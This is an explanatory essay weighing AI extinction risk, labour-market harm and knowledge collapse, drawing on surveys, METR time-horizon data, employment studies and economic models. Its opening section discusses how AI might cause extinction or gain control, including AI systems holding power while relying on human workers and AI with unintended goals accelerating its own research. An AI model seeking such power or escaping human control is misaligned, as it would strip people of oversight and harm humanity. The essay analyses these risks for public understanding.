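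Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate" in September, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The extreme estimates of existential catastrophe that Field cites are 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and below 1%, from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun.

### Could AI actually kill everyone?

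Many sceptics think nobody has described a believable way for AI to cause extinction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They say AI does not compete with us for resources, because it would stop working without the electricity and chips we supply. It can't hunt us unless governments give it weapons of mass destruction, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres we choose to build.

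To do without people, AI would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and robots to repair them. The essay predicts that this will take a long time because robotics advances much more slowly than software. People could also notice the danger and intervene at each step. As long as it still needed people, a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep us alive.

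This is a strong argument against sudden extinction by an AI acting alone. It is weaker against loss of control, since AI systems could hold power while depending on people to run the mines and power stations, just as a dictator depends on workers. It also doesn't cover a person who uses AI to make a pathogen and doesn't care whether the chip factories stay open.

One of the essay's own examples counts against its conclusion. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, which shows that a species need not be intelligent to cause extinctions. But the plants also did this without competing with those animals or hunting them. Once AI could maintain itself, it could do similar damage as a side effect of something else, and the essay itself says that a fully automated economy would make the danger real. The risk therefore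 depends heavily on how fast physical automation comes and on whether people would use the checkpoints. It is discouraging that developers kept releasing more capable models after the hacks of 2026.

### Weak estimates are not low estimates

Nobody has a record of other civilisations that built superintelligence, so there is no base rate, and forecasters who get the answer wrong may never find out. Hinton, who has also given a figure of 20% within 20 years, said that "these numbers are all just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*

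The people who answer are also self-selected. About nine in ten of those Field contacted never replied, and people usually go into AI safety because they already think the danger is serious. The estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. In an earlier post that Longterm Wiki summarises, Christiano gave a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in some way soon after building powerful AI. The periods the estimates cover differ even more. Spread evenly over its period, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.005% a year. Christiano's figure for the next year is about 2,000 times higher, although it refers to takeover, not extinction.

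Poor evidence makes both the highest and the lowest estimates doubtful, so it is no reason to conclude that the risk is small. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% is claiming to know a great deal about systems that do not exist yet.

The best safety budget depends heavily on which estimate is used. The superforecasters' figure works out to about 0.05% per decade, and in Jones's model the best budget is already zero at 0.1%. At Hubinger's 10%, it would be well over a fifth of GDP. If Hubinger has a one-in-ten chance of being right and the superforecasters have a nine-in-ten chance, the average risk is about 1% over the decade, the same as Jones's baseline. Even a one-in-ten weight needs evidence, as Thorstad said of the time of perils. The hacking incidents and the forecasters' poor record on AI progress provide some.

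### Is this still a long-term risk?

It is now much harder to defend the view, still common in 2024, that extinction by AI is a problem for the distant future. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AI better at science than the best human scientists was "too far away to be worth worrying about".

The evaluator METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. They were about an hour in March 2025 and have now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If that pace continued, time horizons would reach a working year of 2,000 hours by about autumn 2028. At the earlier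 pace of a doubling every seven months, they would reach it in mid-2030.

The growth rate of AI time horizons seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

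Tests that use software tasks with checkable answers may also overstate the models' abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap with OpenAI's data stayed at 33 times, real work would trail the benchmark by only about 18 months, the time it takes for horizons to double five times. But Naam finds that the gap is growing. METR's own tests also show a weakness in judgement, as its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

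The worry about long time horizons is that AI will take over AI research and speed up its own development, leaving less time to find and fix unintended goals. Greenblatt thinks full automation of that research, possibly by 2030 or 2031, could fit four or five years of progress into one. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

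Well-informed people still disagree about when superintelligence might arrive. Constantin reports that Christiano sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of it within a year unless the industry slows down. Greenblatt thinks it could arrive by 2032 or 2033, according to StationLM.

The extra years would matter a great deal for safety research and give people more of the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues count on. But even if superintelligence took twice as long as Greenblatt suggests, it would arrive by about 2040, within the lifetimes of most people alive today.

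## How serious are job loss, inequality and concentrated wealth?

Economic harm is easier to observe than the risk of extinction, because governments measure jobs and wages every month. But it is hard to tell how much of any change AI caused.

### How automation changes jobs and wages

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat a job as a bundle of tasks. An insurance clerk reads claims, checks them against policies, phones customers and settles disputes. Suppose AI learns to read and check claims more cheaply than the clerk can:

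1. The insurer needs fewer clerks to process the same number of claims.
2. Its costs fall. If it lowers its premiums, people buy more insurance or spend the savings on something else, and businesses hire workers to meet that demand.
3. New tasks may appear, such as auditing the AI's decisions.

The first step reduces the demand for labour and the other two raise it, so the model alone doesn't reveal whether jobs will be lost overall. Much depends on how customers respond to lower prices. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites a study in which AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15% more issues per hour. A firm could then handle the same number of issues with 13% fewer staff. But suppose it passes the whole saving on to its clients. If output per worker rises by a factor $A$, and demand rises by $\varepsilon$ per cent for each 1% fall in price,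 employment changes by a factor of about

$$A^{\varepsilon-1}$$

With $A = 1.15$, the firm needs 7% fewer workers if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the same number if it is 1, and 15% more if it is 2.

The average wage is output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income. If AI raises output per worker by 10% while labour's share falls from 60% to 54%, the average wage falls by 1%.

Freelancers have already seen both losses and gains. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), writing jobs on one platform fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Other research found that demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. Few of the writers could have switched to programming that quickly.

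### Acemoglu's estimate, and what has changed since

In 2024 Acemoglu used the task model to estimate how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

- **Exposure:** AI could affect about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
- **Profitability:** automating about 23% of those would pay within ten years, a figure borrowed from a study of computer vision.
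- **Savings:** AI would cut the labour cost of those tasks by about 27%.
- **Labour's share:** labour makes up about 53.5% of their total cost.

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

That is 0.66% over a decade. Acemoglu then lowered it to about 0.5%, because the remaining tasks would be harder for AI to learn. "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years," he says in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, though he calls it disappointing compared with the industry's promises.

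Later progress has made the savings figure look much too low for some tasks. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's calculation with one by Anthropic, which found that its model Claude made tasks 9 to 12 times faster. Doing a task in a tenth of the time saves 90% of the labour. Replacing 27% with 90% in Acemoglu's formula gives 2.2%. Also leaving out the profitability discount, as Anthropic does, gives 9.6%.

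The higher figure is probably too high for the same tasks. People bring Claude the work they expect it to do well, and a paralegal who saves five minutes on a draft may lose them setting up the tool and checking for errors. But the 19.9% exposure figure reflects what models could do around 2023. The best models now often finish day-long software tasks that models could not reliably finish then.

The formula also leaves out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* considers this the paper's biggest problem and argues that even fairly mild changes in how research is done could double productivity growth. That objection has become stronger. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), points to AI's role in resolving the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, in protein research, and in speeding up AI research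 itself.

Workers' reports suggest that AI may already have produced the gain Acemoglu expected over a decade. Workers say AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026). If labour is about 60% of costs and they use all the saved time to produce more, output would rise by 0.8% to 1.3%.

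National statistics don't clearly show that generative AI has raised productivity. Carollo and colleagues find that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Ma (2026) reports the opposite view in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. Workers may also overestimate the time they save, or spend it on things other than work.

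### Are young workers losing out?

The best-known evidence of lost jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%.

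Employment has fallen among young people because firms are hiring fewer of them. They are no more likely than before to leave or be laid off. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising. This is the best evidence in the study that AI is responsible, since high interest rates would hardly affect the two groups of occupations differently.

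Education is a more serious rival explanation. The table compares young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records since 2018:

| What the comparison adjusts for | Relative change in employment, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
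| All three | −8.0 points |

The last figure is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Graduates might be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI might be especially good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of its effect. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) provides some evidence that the problem is not limited to graduates. Among young workers without a bachelor's degree, employment fell by about 15% between early 2023 and early 2026 in the occupations where AI exposure had grown most, and rose by about 2% in those where it had grown least.

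Earlier recessions give another reason for caution. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government data to compare young and older workers in industries that are exposed to AI today, including in years before generative AI. Relative to older workers and other industries, young workers' employment in exposed industries has fallen by about 16% recently. It fell by about 15% in the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and by about 18% after 2008. Nervous employers often stop hiring beginners, and those in exposed industries seem especially prone to this.

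Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier downturns, but in the recent episode their employment seems to have held up. That fits the idea that AI replaces beginners and helps experienced staff, though the estimate for older workers is imprecise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

### The studies that find almost nothing

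Denmark has some of the best data for testing whether people who use AI earn or work less. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, in late 2023 and again in 2024, and linked the answers to official employment records. A later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, rules out effects on average earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. This also holds for heavy users and for early-career jobs. Employers did reorganise work, adding tasks such as overseeing AI, and some users moved into better-paid occupations.

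Across Europe, workers in occupations that use more AI report more change in their tasks. But *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that the link between AI use and lost tasks disappears when workers are compared within the same occupation. People whose jobs were already changing may be more likely to start using AI. In the United States, an October 2026 update by Yale's Budget Lab again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

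Studies that find "no clear link" between AI and employment could still have missed job losses. In their study of null results, Meng and Chen calculated what would have happened if employers had turned every hour saved by AI into job cuts. American workers used AI for only 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours, so even this extreme case would have produced a small fall in employment. When Meng and Chen re-estimated two of the main comparisons, neither could exclude a fall of that size. Their calculation makes the doubtful assumption that jobs respond to AI in the same way in every occupation. Still, they are right that present data can rule out a collapse in employment but can't show that AI has no effect on jobs.

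The wider American labour market looks healthy for people who already have jobs. Unemployment was 4.03% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025 (Berger, 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*), and layoffs in September were only 1% of payrolls (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Finding a new job is harder. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would have produced. AI may account for some of these, but so may high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Extending the 2005–2019 trend to 2026 is also a rough way to estimate what would have happened without AI.

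### Call centres

If AI is replacing workers anywhere, we would expect to see it in call centres, where much of the work is answering routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarterly readings, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment has stalled or shrunk while other white-collar employment has kept growing.

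In these middle-income countries, half of the workers who change jobs go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. Only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher.

The Philippines seems to contradict this. Its contact centres and business process firms added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, taking the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times. Both figures can be right, because companies in rich countries may be moving work to Manila while AI reduces the total amount of work, and the Philippine count includes back-office services as well as call centres. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is fuelling the industry's expansion. But the Philippines might have added even more jobs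 without AI, and an industry total doesn't show how many.

Revelio's figures look like early displacement, but a fall of 5.3% in nearly three years is slow for one of the most exposed occupations.

### Who gets the gains?

So far AI has probably created more American jobs than it has destroyed, because companies are spending so much on data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate the effects of this spending. Spending above the earlier trend reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, so it raised GDP by only 0.3%. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brings the total to 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

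These gains come from demand and could disappear. If the building and the stock gains both ended, growth in the same model would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Furman also sees early signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large".

The gains in wealth are much more lopsided. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Rich households own most shares, so most of the gains went to people who were already well off.

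High costs could keep the AI industry concentrated in a few companies, because a start-up can't easily match their spending. A one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Five companies (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) raised their combined capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and it should exceed $800 billion in 2026. That is more than their operations bring in, so they increasingly borrow or lease.

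Free, downloadable models limit what these companies can charge. Carollo and colleagues note that such models, many of them from China, are improving quickly, although fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI were using one in March 2026. If these models become popular, more of the benefit will go to customers as lower prices. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) disputes the idea that the boom serves only oligarchs and compares AI with the internet, which brought households large benefits through online shopping and fast connections. Share prices and GDP don't measure such benefits well.

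AI could widen or narrow pay gaps between workers. In the customer support study, the least experienced workers gained most, which would narrow the gap between beginners and veterans. But beginners have to be hired first, and the ADP data suggest that they are having trouble finding work.

### The case for putting economic harm first

People who rank economic harm first usually argue that it is already under way, that it affects a large part of the population, and that governments can measure it and know roughly what to do about it. The labour-market evidence only partly supports the first claim, which is fair for call centres and plausible for young people's job prospects. American workers as a whole have not suffered much yet.

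Much larger losses may be coming. The Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers, and the McKinsey Global Institute expects 6 to 16 million to need a new occupation by 2035, Lichtenberg reports. A rough estimate of the lost income allows a comparison with extinction. Nine per cent of about 160 million workers is about 14.4 million people. If each lost $150,000 over the rest of their career, an illustrative figure, the total would be about $2.2 trillion.

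At Jones's figure of $100,000 per person, a 1% risk of extinction costs 340 million Americans $34 trillion. The earnings lost to economic displacement are about a fifteenth of that. But at the superforecasters' rate of about 0.05% per decade, the extinction risk costs $1.7 trillion over ten years, slightly less than the lost earnings. Someone who accepts the lower probability can therefore rank economic harm first without dismissing extinction.

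The sum gives a dollar lost by a laid-off clerk the same weight as a dollar lost by a millionaire, though the clerk will miss it more. It also leaves out future generations and everyone outside the United States, and it uses the top of Goldman's range.

Known policies make economic harm more tractable, which strengthens the case for prioritizing it. Governments can pay unemployment benefits, top up the wages of people who take worse jobs, and tax profits to fund both. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown. The Straits Times recommends paid apprenticeships, because AI may take over the simple tasks on which recruits used to learn. It also recommends that governments judge training by whether people get jobs, keep them and earn more. Familiar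 policies can still fail. For example, "upskilling" is of little use if nobody knows which skills employers will want.

### Could workers lose power as well as income?

Sperling would rather keep people in work than compensate them for losing it, partly because "tighter job markets give workers options". A nurse with three job offers can ask for a raise, and a hospital that can't replace its nurses has to negotiate when they strike. If AI could do most of their work, the hospital could let the strike continue.

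The more worrying economic argument is that employers who no longer need workers can keep more of the income, and the owners can spend part of it on lobbying, election campaigns and media companies to push for laws that protect their wealth. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies also has less financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, much as some oil states can neglect theirs. If this goes far enough, it becomes part of gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture.

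There is little sign of it in wages so far. American pay grew at an annual rate of about 3.65% in the three months to November, according to Berger, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers are adjusting through hiring rather than base pay. But low hiring already weakens workers' bargaining power somewhat, because even those in no danger of being laid off have fewer other offers.

People can lose economic power without losing political power. Retired people do little paid work and can't threaten to strike, but they vote in large numbers, and politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. This suggests that citizens without jobs could still defend their interests in a functioning democracy. The example is less reassuring for countries with weak elections, or for a future in which most voters depend on a few companies for their income.

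### Is the harm temporary?

Many people doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year and a half later, unemployment is 4%. The writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, says "you have to try really hard" to see any movement towards Amodei's figures. Amodei has since conceded that when AI does 90% of a job, people may all move to the other 10%.

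The forecast could still come true by 2030, and a period of economic growth is a poor test of it. Goldman points out that the share of Americans in routine jobs fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover after each one. Its economists expect AI displacement to have a larger effect after 2027.

Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI won't cause unemployment that is both as bad as that of 2009–13 and longer-lasting. Berger asks what all the extra output would be for if nobody could afford it. Part of the answer is that wealthy owners can buy a lot, including more data centres, so output could grow for some time without most people sharing in it. Berger still expects changes that are "often very unpleasant", with falling wages and costly moves for affected workers.

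Earlier forecasts failed largely because people could learn the new tasks that machines created. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that "the generality of human capability" kept people employed and raised their wages. Earlier machines lacked that generality; a loom, for example, could not learn to repair looms. An AI system that learns new tasks as quickly and cheaply as people would take many of the new jobs too, and the third step of the task model would no longer help workers much. Whether AI becomes that general matters more here than the record of past predictions.

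The main reason to rank economic harm below extinction is that societies can recover from it. American inequality was very high in the 1920s and fell sharply by the 1950s. That precedent is encouraging, but employers and armies needed millions of people during those decades, and the worry is that AI will soon end that need. Individuals also recover less fully than economies do. For example, someone who doesn't get a proper job in their twenties may never catch up.

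Growth from AI could pay for compensating workers. Suppose national income is 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. AI raises it to 120 but cuts the workers' share to 45%, so workers get 54 and owners get 66. Transferring 6 from owners to workers would return the workers to 60 and still leave the owners with 60, which is 50% more than they had before.

Getting the owners to hand over the 6 is difficult. Workers could once have won it by striking or by voting for a party that promised it. If they can no longer strike effectively, and the owners have more money to spend on politics, a tax that everybody could easily afford may never pass. Sharing the gains across borders is harder still. Congress can tax an American AI company to help a clerk in Ohio, but a call-centre worker in Manila can't vote in American elections, and the Philippine government has little power over the company's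 profits.

This reply is a reason to set up the tax and the payments early, while employers still need most workers, but it doesn't show that compensation will fail. Nobody yet knows how many people will need the payments, so a law could make them rise as labour's share of income falls. They would then stay small if the feared losses never came.

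## Could AI reduce what people collectively know?

Tax revenue can replace lost wages, but not what people would have learned from the work and passed on to others. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) argues that AI could shrink this shared supply of knowledge even while it helps everyone who uses it. In the worst case, which the paper calls knowledge collapse, people stop adding to general knowledge and the shared supply disappears. Other researchers use the term for a narrowing of the knowledge people see. For example, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports that chatbots expose people to a smaller range of knowledge than a web search does.

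General knowledge is useful to a whole community, while context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation. A doctor needs to know how a disease works and also what is wrong with the patient in the room. The argument about AI has four steps:

1. Learning produces both kinds of knowledge at once. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs their own system, and can also post the solution where thousands of others will find it.
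2. People make the effort almost entirely for the private benefit, because one person's addition to general knowledge is too small to make a difference to them.
3. AI that gives good advice about a person's own situation provides much of that private benefit, so people study less.
4. They then add less to general knowledge. That makes studying less worthwhile for the next people, since the details of a case are of little use to someone who doesn't understand the subject.

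### The stock of shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of general knowledge, $X$, by how precisely people can estimate some changing fact about the world, such as which treatments work. In each period, people's learning adds a contribution $C$. The world then changes, and some of what they know goes out of date. The next period's stock, $X'$, is given by

$$\frac{1}{X'} = \frac{1}{X + C} + \Sigma^2$$

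where $\Sigma^2$ is how much the world changes between periods.

Suppose $\Sigma^2$ is 0.1, the stock is 5 and people contribute 5. Then $1/X'$ is 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the stock stays at 5. If AI halves the contribution to 2.5, the stock falls to 4.29 in the next period, then to 4.04, and eventually settles at 3.90. The practical loss is smaller than the fall in the stock suggests. People's general judgements are close enough to the truth to be useful 97.5% of the time with a stock of 5, and 95.2% of the time with a stock of 3.90.

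That example holds the contribution at 2.5, but in the full model people study less as the stock falls. Each person chooses the effort $e$ at which a little more would cost as much as it gained:

$$\Delta \cdot G(X) \cdot \lambda \cdot g\left(\sigma^{-2} + \lambda e + \tau\right) = e^{\alpha - 1}$$

The left-hand side is the benefit of a little more effort. $\Delta$ is the extra value of getting both the general and the specific judgement right, $G(X)$ is the chance that the general one is right, and $\lambda$ is how much people learn about their own situation from a unit of effort. The sum in brackets is everything they know about that situation, made up of what they knew already ($\sigma^{-2}$), what they learn through effort ($\lambda e$) and what they learn from the AI ($\tau$). The function $g$ is the gain from knowing slightly more, and it shrinks as the sum grows, so accurate AI reduces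 the benefit of effort. The right-hand side is the burden of a little more effort, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises.

### When would a decline become a collapse?

The decline can feed on itself, because a smaller stock lowers $G(X)$ and gives people less reason to study. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a community with very little general knowledge will lose the rest if

$$\alpha - 1 < \tfrac{1}{4}$$

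The quantity $1/(\alpha-1)$ is the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%. Collapse is therefore stable only if the elasticity is above 4. At exactly 4, a 10% fall in the payoff would cut effort by about a third.

The threshold comes from comparing the effort needed with the effort people choose to make. When the stock is small, maintaining it takes effort proportional to $X^2$, while people supply effort proportional to $X^{1/(2(\alpha-1))}$. Suppose the stock shrinks to a hundredth of its size. The effort needed then falls to a ten-thousandth of what it was. With an elasticity of 5, the effort supplied falls to a hundred-thousandth, which is too little, and the stock shrinks to nothing. With an elasticity of 2, the effort supplied falls only to a hundredth, and the stock recovers.

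A high elasticity makes collapse possible without making it likely. If the elasticity in the earlier example is 5, and we ignore that each hour of study becomes more valuable as people study less, halving contributions leaves the stock at about 3.7 rather than 3.90. Collapse would become unavoidable only if AI reduced what people contribute at any given stock by about 88%. Just before that point, the stock would be about 0.57, and general judgements would be right only 55% of the time.

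Nobody has measured the elasticity. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider this the most important gap in the argument, and they expect the elasticity to vary a lot between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, and can be sued for mistakes, so they will probably keep learning even if a machine gives good answers. An elasticity above 4 seems implausible for surgeons, but perhaps not for people who only need a working spreadsheet.

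How much AI could reduce collective knowledge also depends on whether people study less or more when general knowledge gets worse. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) builds on Rogers' paradox, from research on social learning. Copying other people takes little effort, but it is worthwhile only while enough of them still find things out for themselves. As copied answers become outdated, finding things out for oneself becomes more worthwhile, which limits the decline in knowledge. Collins and colleagues, whose work the paper reviews, found that people can escape the paradox if they relearn something themselves after a copied answer fails.

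Acemoglu and colleagues get the opposite result because they assume that knowing the details of a case is worthless without general knowledge. Which account fits better probably depends on how easily people notice mistakes. A programmer who sees a bad fix crash the program has a reason to investigate, but a patient may never learn that medical advice was wrong.

### Can better advice leave people worse off?

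As AI advice becomes more accurate, welfare in the model can rise at first and then fall. Once the advice is good, further improvements help people's decisions only slightly, while the loss of general knowledge does more harm. This happens even if the elasticity is below 4. In that case, a community can't suddenly fall into collapse, but people's effort and welfare still shrink towards zero as accuracy increases without limit.

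Better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare, because the same effort then benefits more people and gives them more reason to study. It also raises how accurate AI can be before a collapse in collective knowledge becomes unavoidable, but with steeply diminishing returns. In a large community, making the pool ten times bigger raises that threshold by only a fixed amount.

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show why an AI system trained on everybody's writing might not improve what people collectively know. In their model, everyone starts with a rough estimate of some quantity and repeatedly averages it with the estimates of people they know. An AI system also combines everyone's current estimates and feeds the result back to them. If one group posts far more online than another, the AI gives that group's estimate more weight, and the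 other group moves towards it. When the developer retrains the system, the second group's borrowed opinions are treated as new evidence.

Some range of training weights can reliably improve learning across different kinds of community if the system updates slowly enough, but no range does if it updates too quickly. Local or specialised systems help in every setting the model covers, and replacing them with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one topic. These results concern how well people combine what they already know, since no new information enters the model after the start.

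*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a related problem, in which AI systems trained on the output of earlier systems become less accurate and less varied. Knowledge collapse is a decline in what people learn, so it could happen even if AI systems kept improving.

### Are people sharing less?

The clearest decline is on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers ask and answer questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports that new questions per month fell 99%, from 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 969 in September 2026.

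AI did not cause all of the decline in Stack Overflow questions. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), the yearly total had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and newcomers had long complained about hostile moderation. The best evidence that AI contributed comes from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), whose work Kallel and El Louadi summarise. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms and to regions where people had limited access to ChatGPT. The comparison doesn't cover later years, but it is hard to think of another cause that could have emptied the site so quickly.

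Many of the missing questions would have repeated old ones, and losing those does little harm. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that Neha Sharma and Simin Li checked this with 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. They called a question novel if it combined topic labels that had never appeared together. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month.

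This was reassuring in 2023, but it no longer is. Sharma and Li's figures imply that programmers were asking about 43,000 novel questions a month. Even if every question asked in September 2026 was novel, that number had fallen by about 98%.

The company's senior vice-president of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that people are confusing a change in how programmers get their knowledge with a loss of the knowledge itself. That is fair for the archive, which still holds roughly 24 million questions. But an archive goes out of date as programming tools change, which $\Sigma^2$ represents in the stock equation.

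New knowledge may also have moved elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers could be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, and that some of it may end up in AI training data. A fix that an AI agent finds in a private session still exists, but other programmers can't read or correct it. If the AI's developer trains on that session, the fix helps future users of its model without becoming public.

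Kallel and El Louadi also suggest a test. If public knowledge in a field erodes badly enough, AI advice that depends on it should eventually get worse. So far, AI has instead become better at programming, as the growth in METR's time horizons shows. One likely reason is that a model can run code to check whether it works. The improvement is good evidence that AI can keep getting better at programming without a busy public forum, but it doesn't show that programmers are still learning as much from each other.

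Evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. PPC Land reports that human traffic fell by 8% in a year, while total visits rose because of automated crawlers. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Lyu and colleagues (2025), which found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But people seldom write an encyclopaedia article to solve a problem of their own, so personalised advice takes away less of their reason to contribute. The greater danger may be that Wikipedia recruits fewer editors if fewer people visit it.

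### Do people learn less when AI helps?

In an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), some participants wrote essays with a language model and others wrote unaided. Those who used AI showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and most couldn't quote from essays they had just written. When they later wrote without AI, they did worse than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi treat this as weak evidence because the study was small and short, and neuroscientists dispute whether lower connectivity means worse thinking. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite longer-term assessments by Budiyono and colleagues (2025), which reported similar effects on Indonesian students' independent writing skills.

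Studies of AI at work look more encouraging, but they usually measure how well people perform while using it. In the customer support study from the previous section, beginners improved the most, but researchers would have to test them without the AI to find out whether they had learned anything. People who use AI might also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they find. Kallel and El Louadi think that if this were common, the main mechanism of the collapse model would fail.

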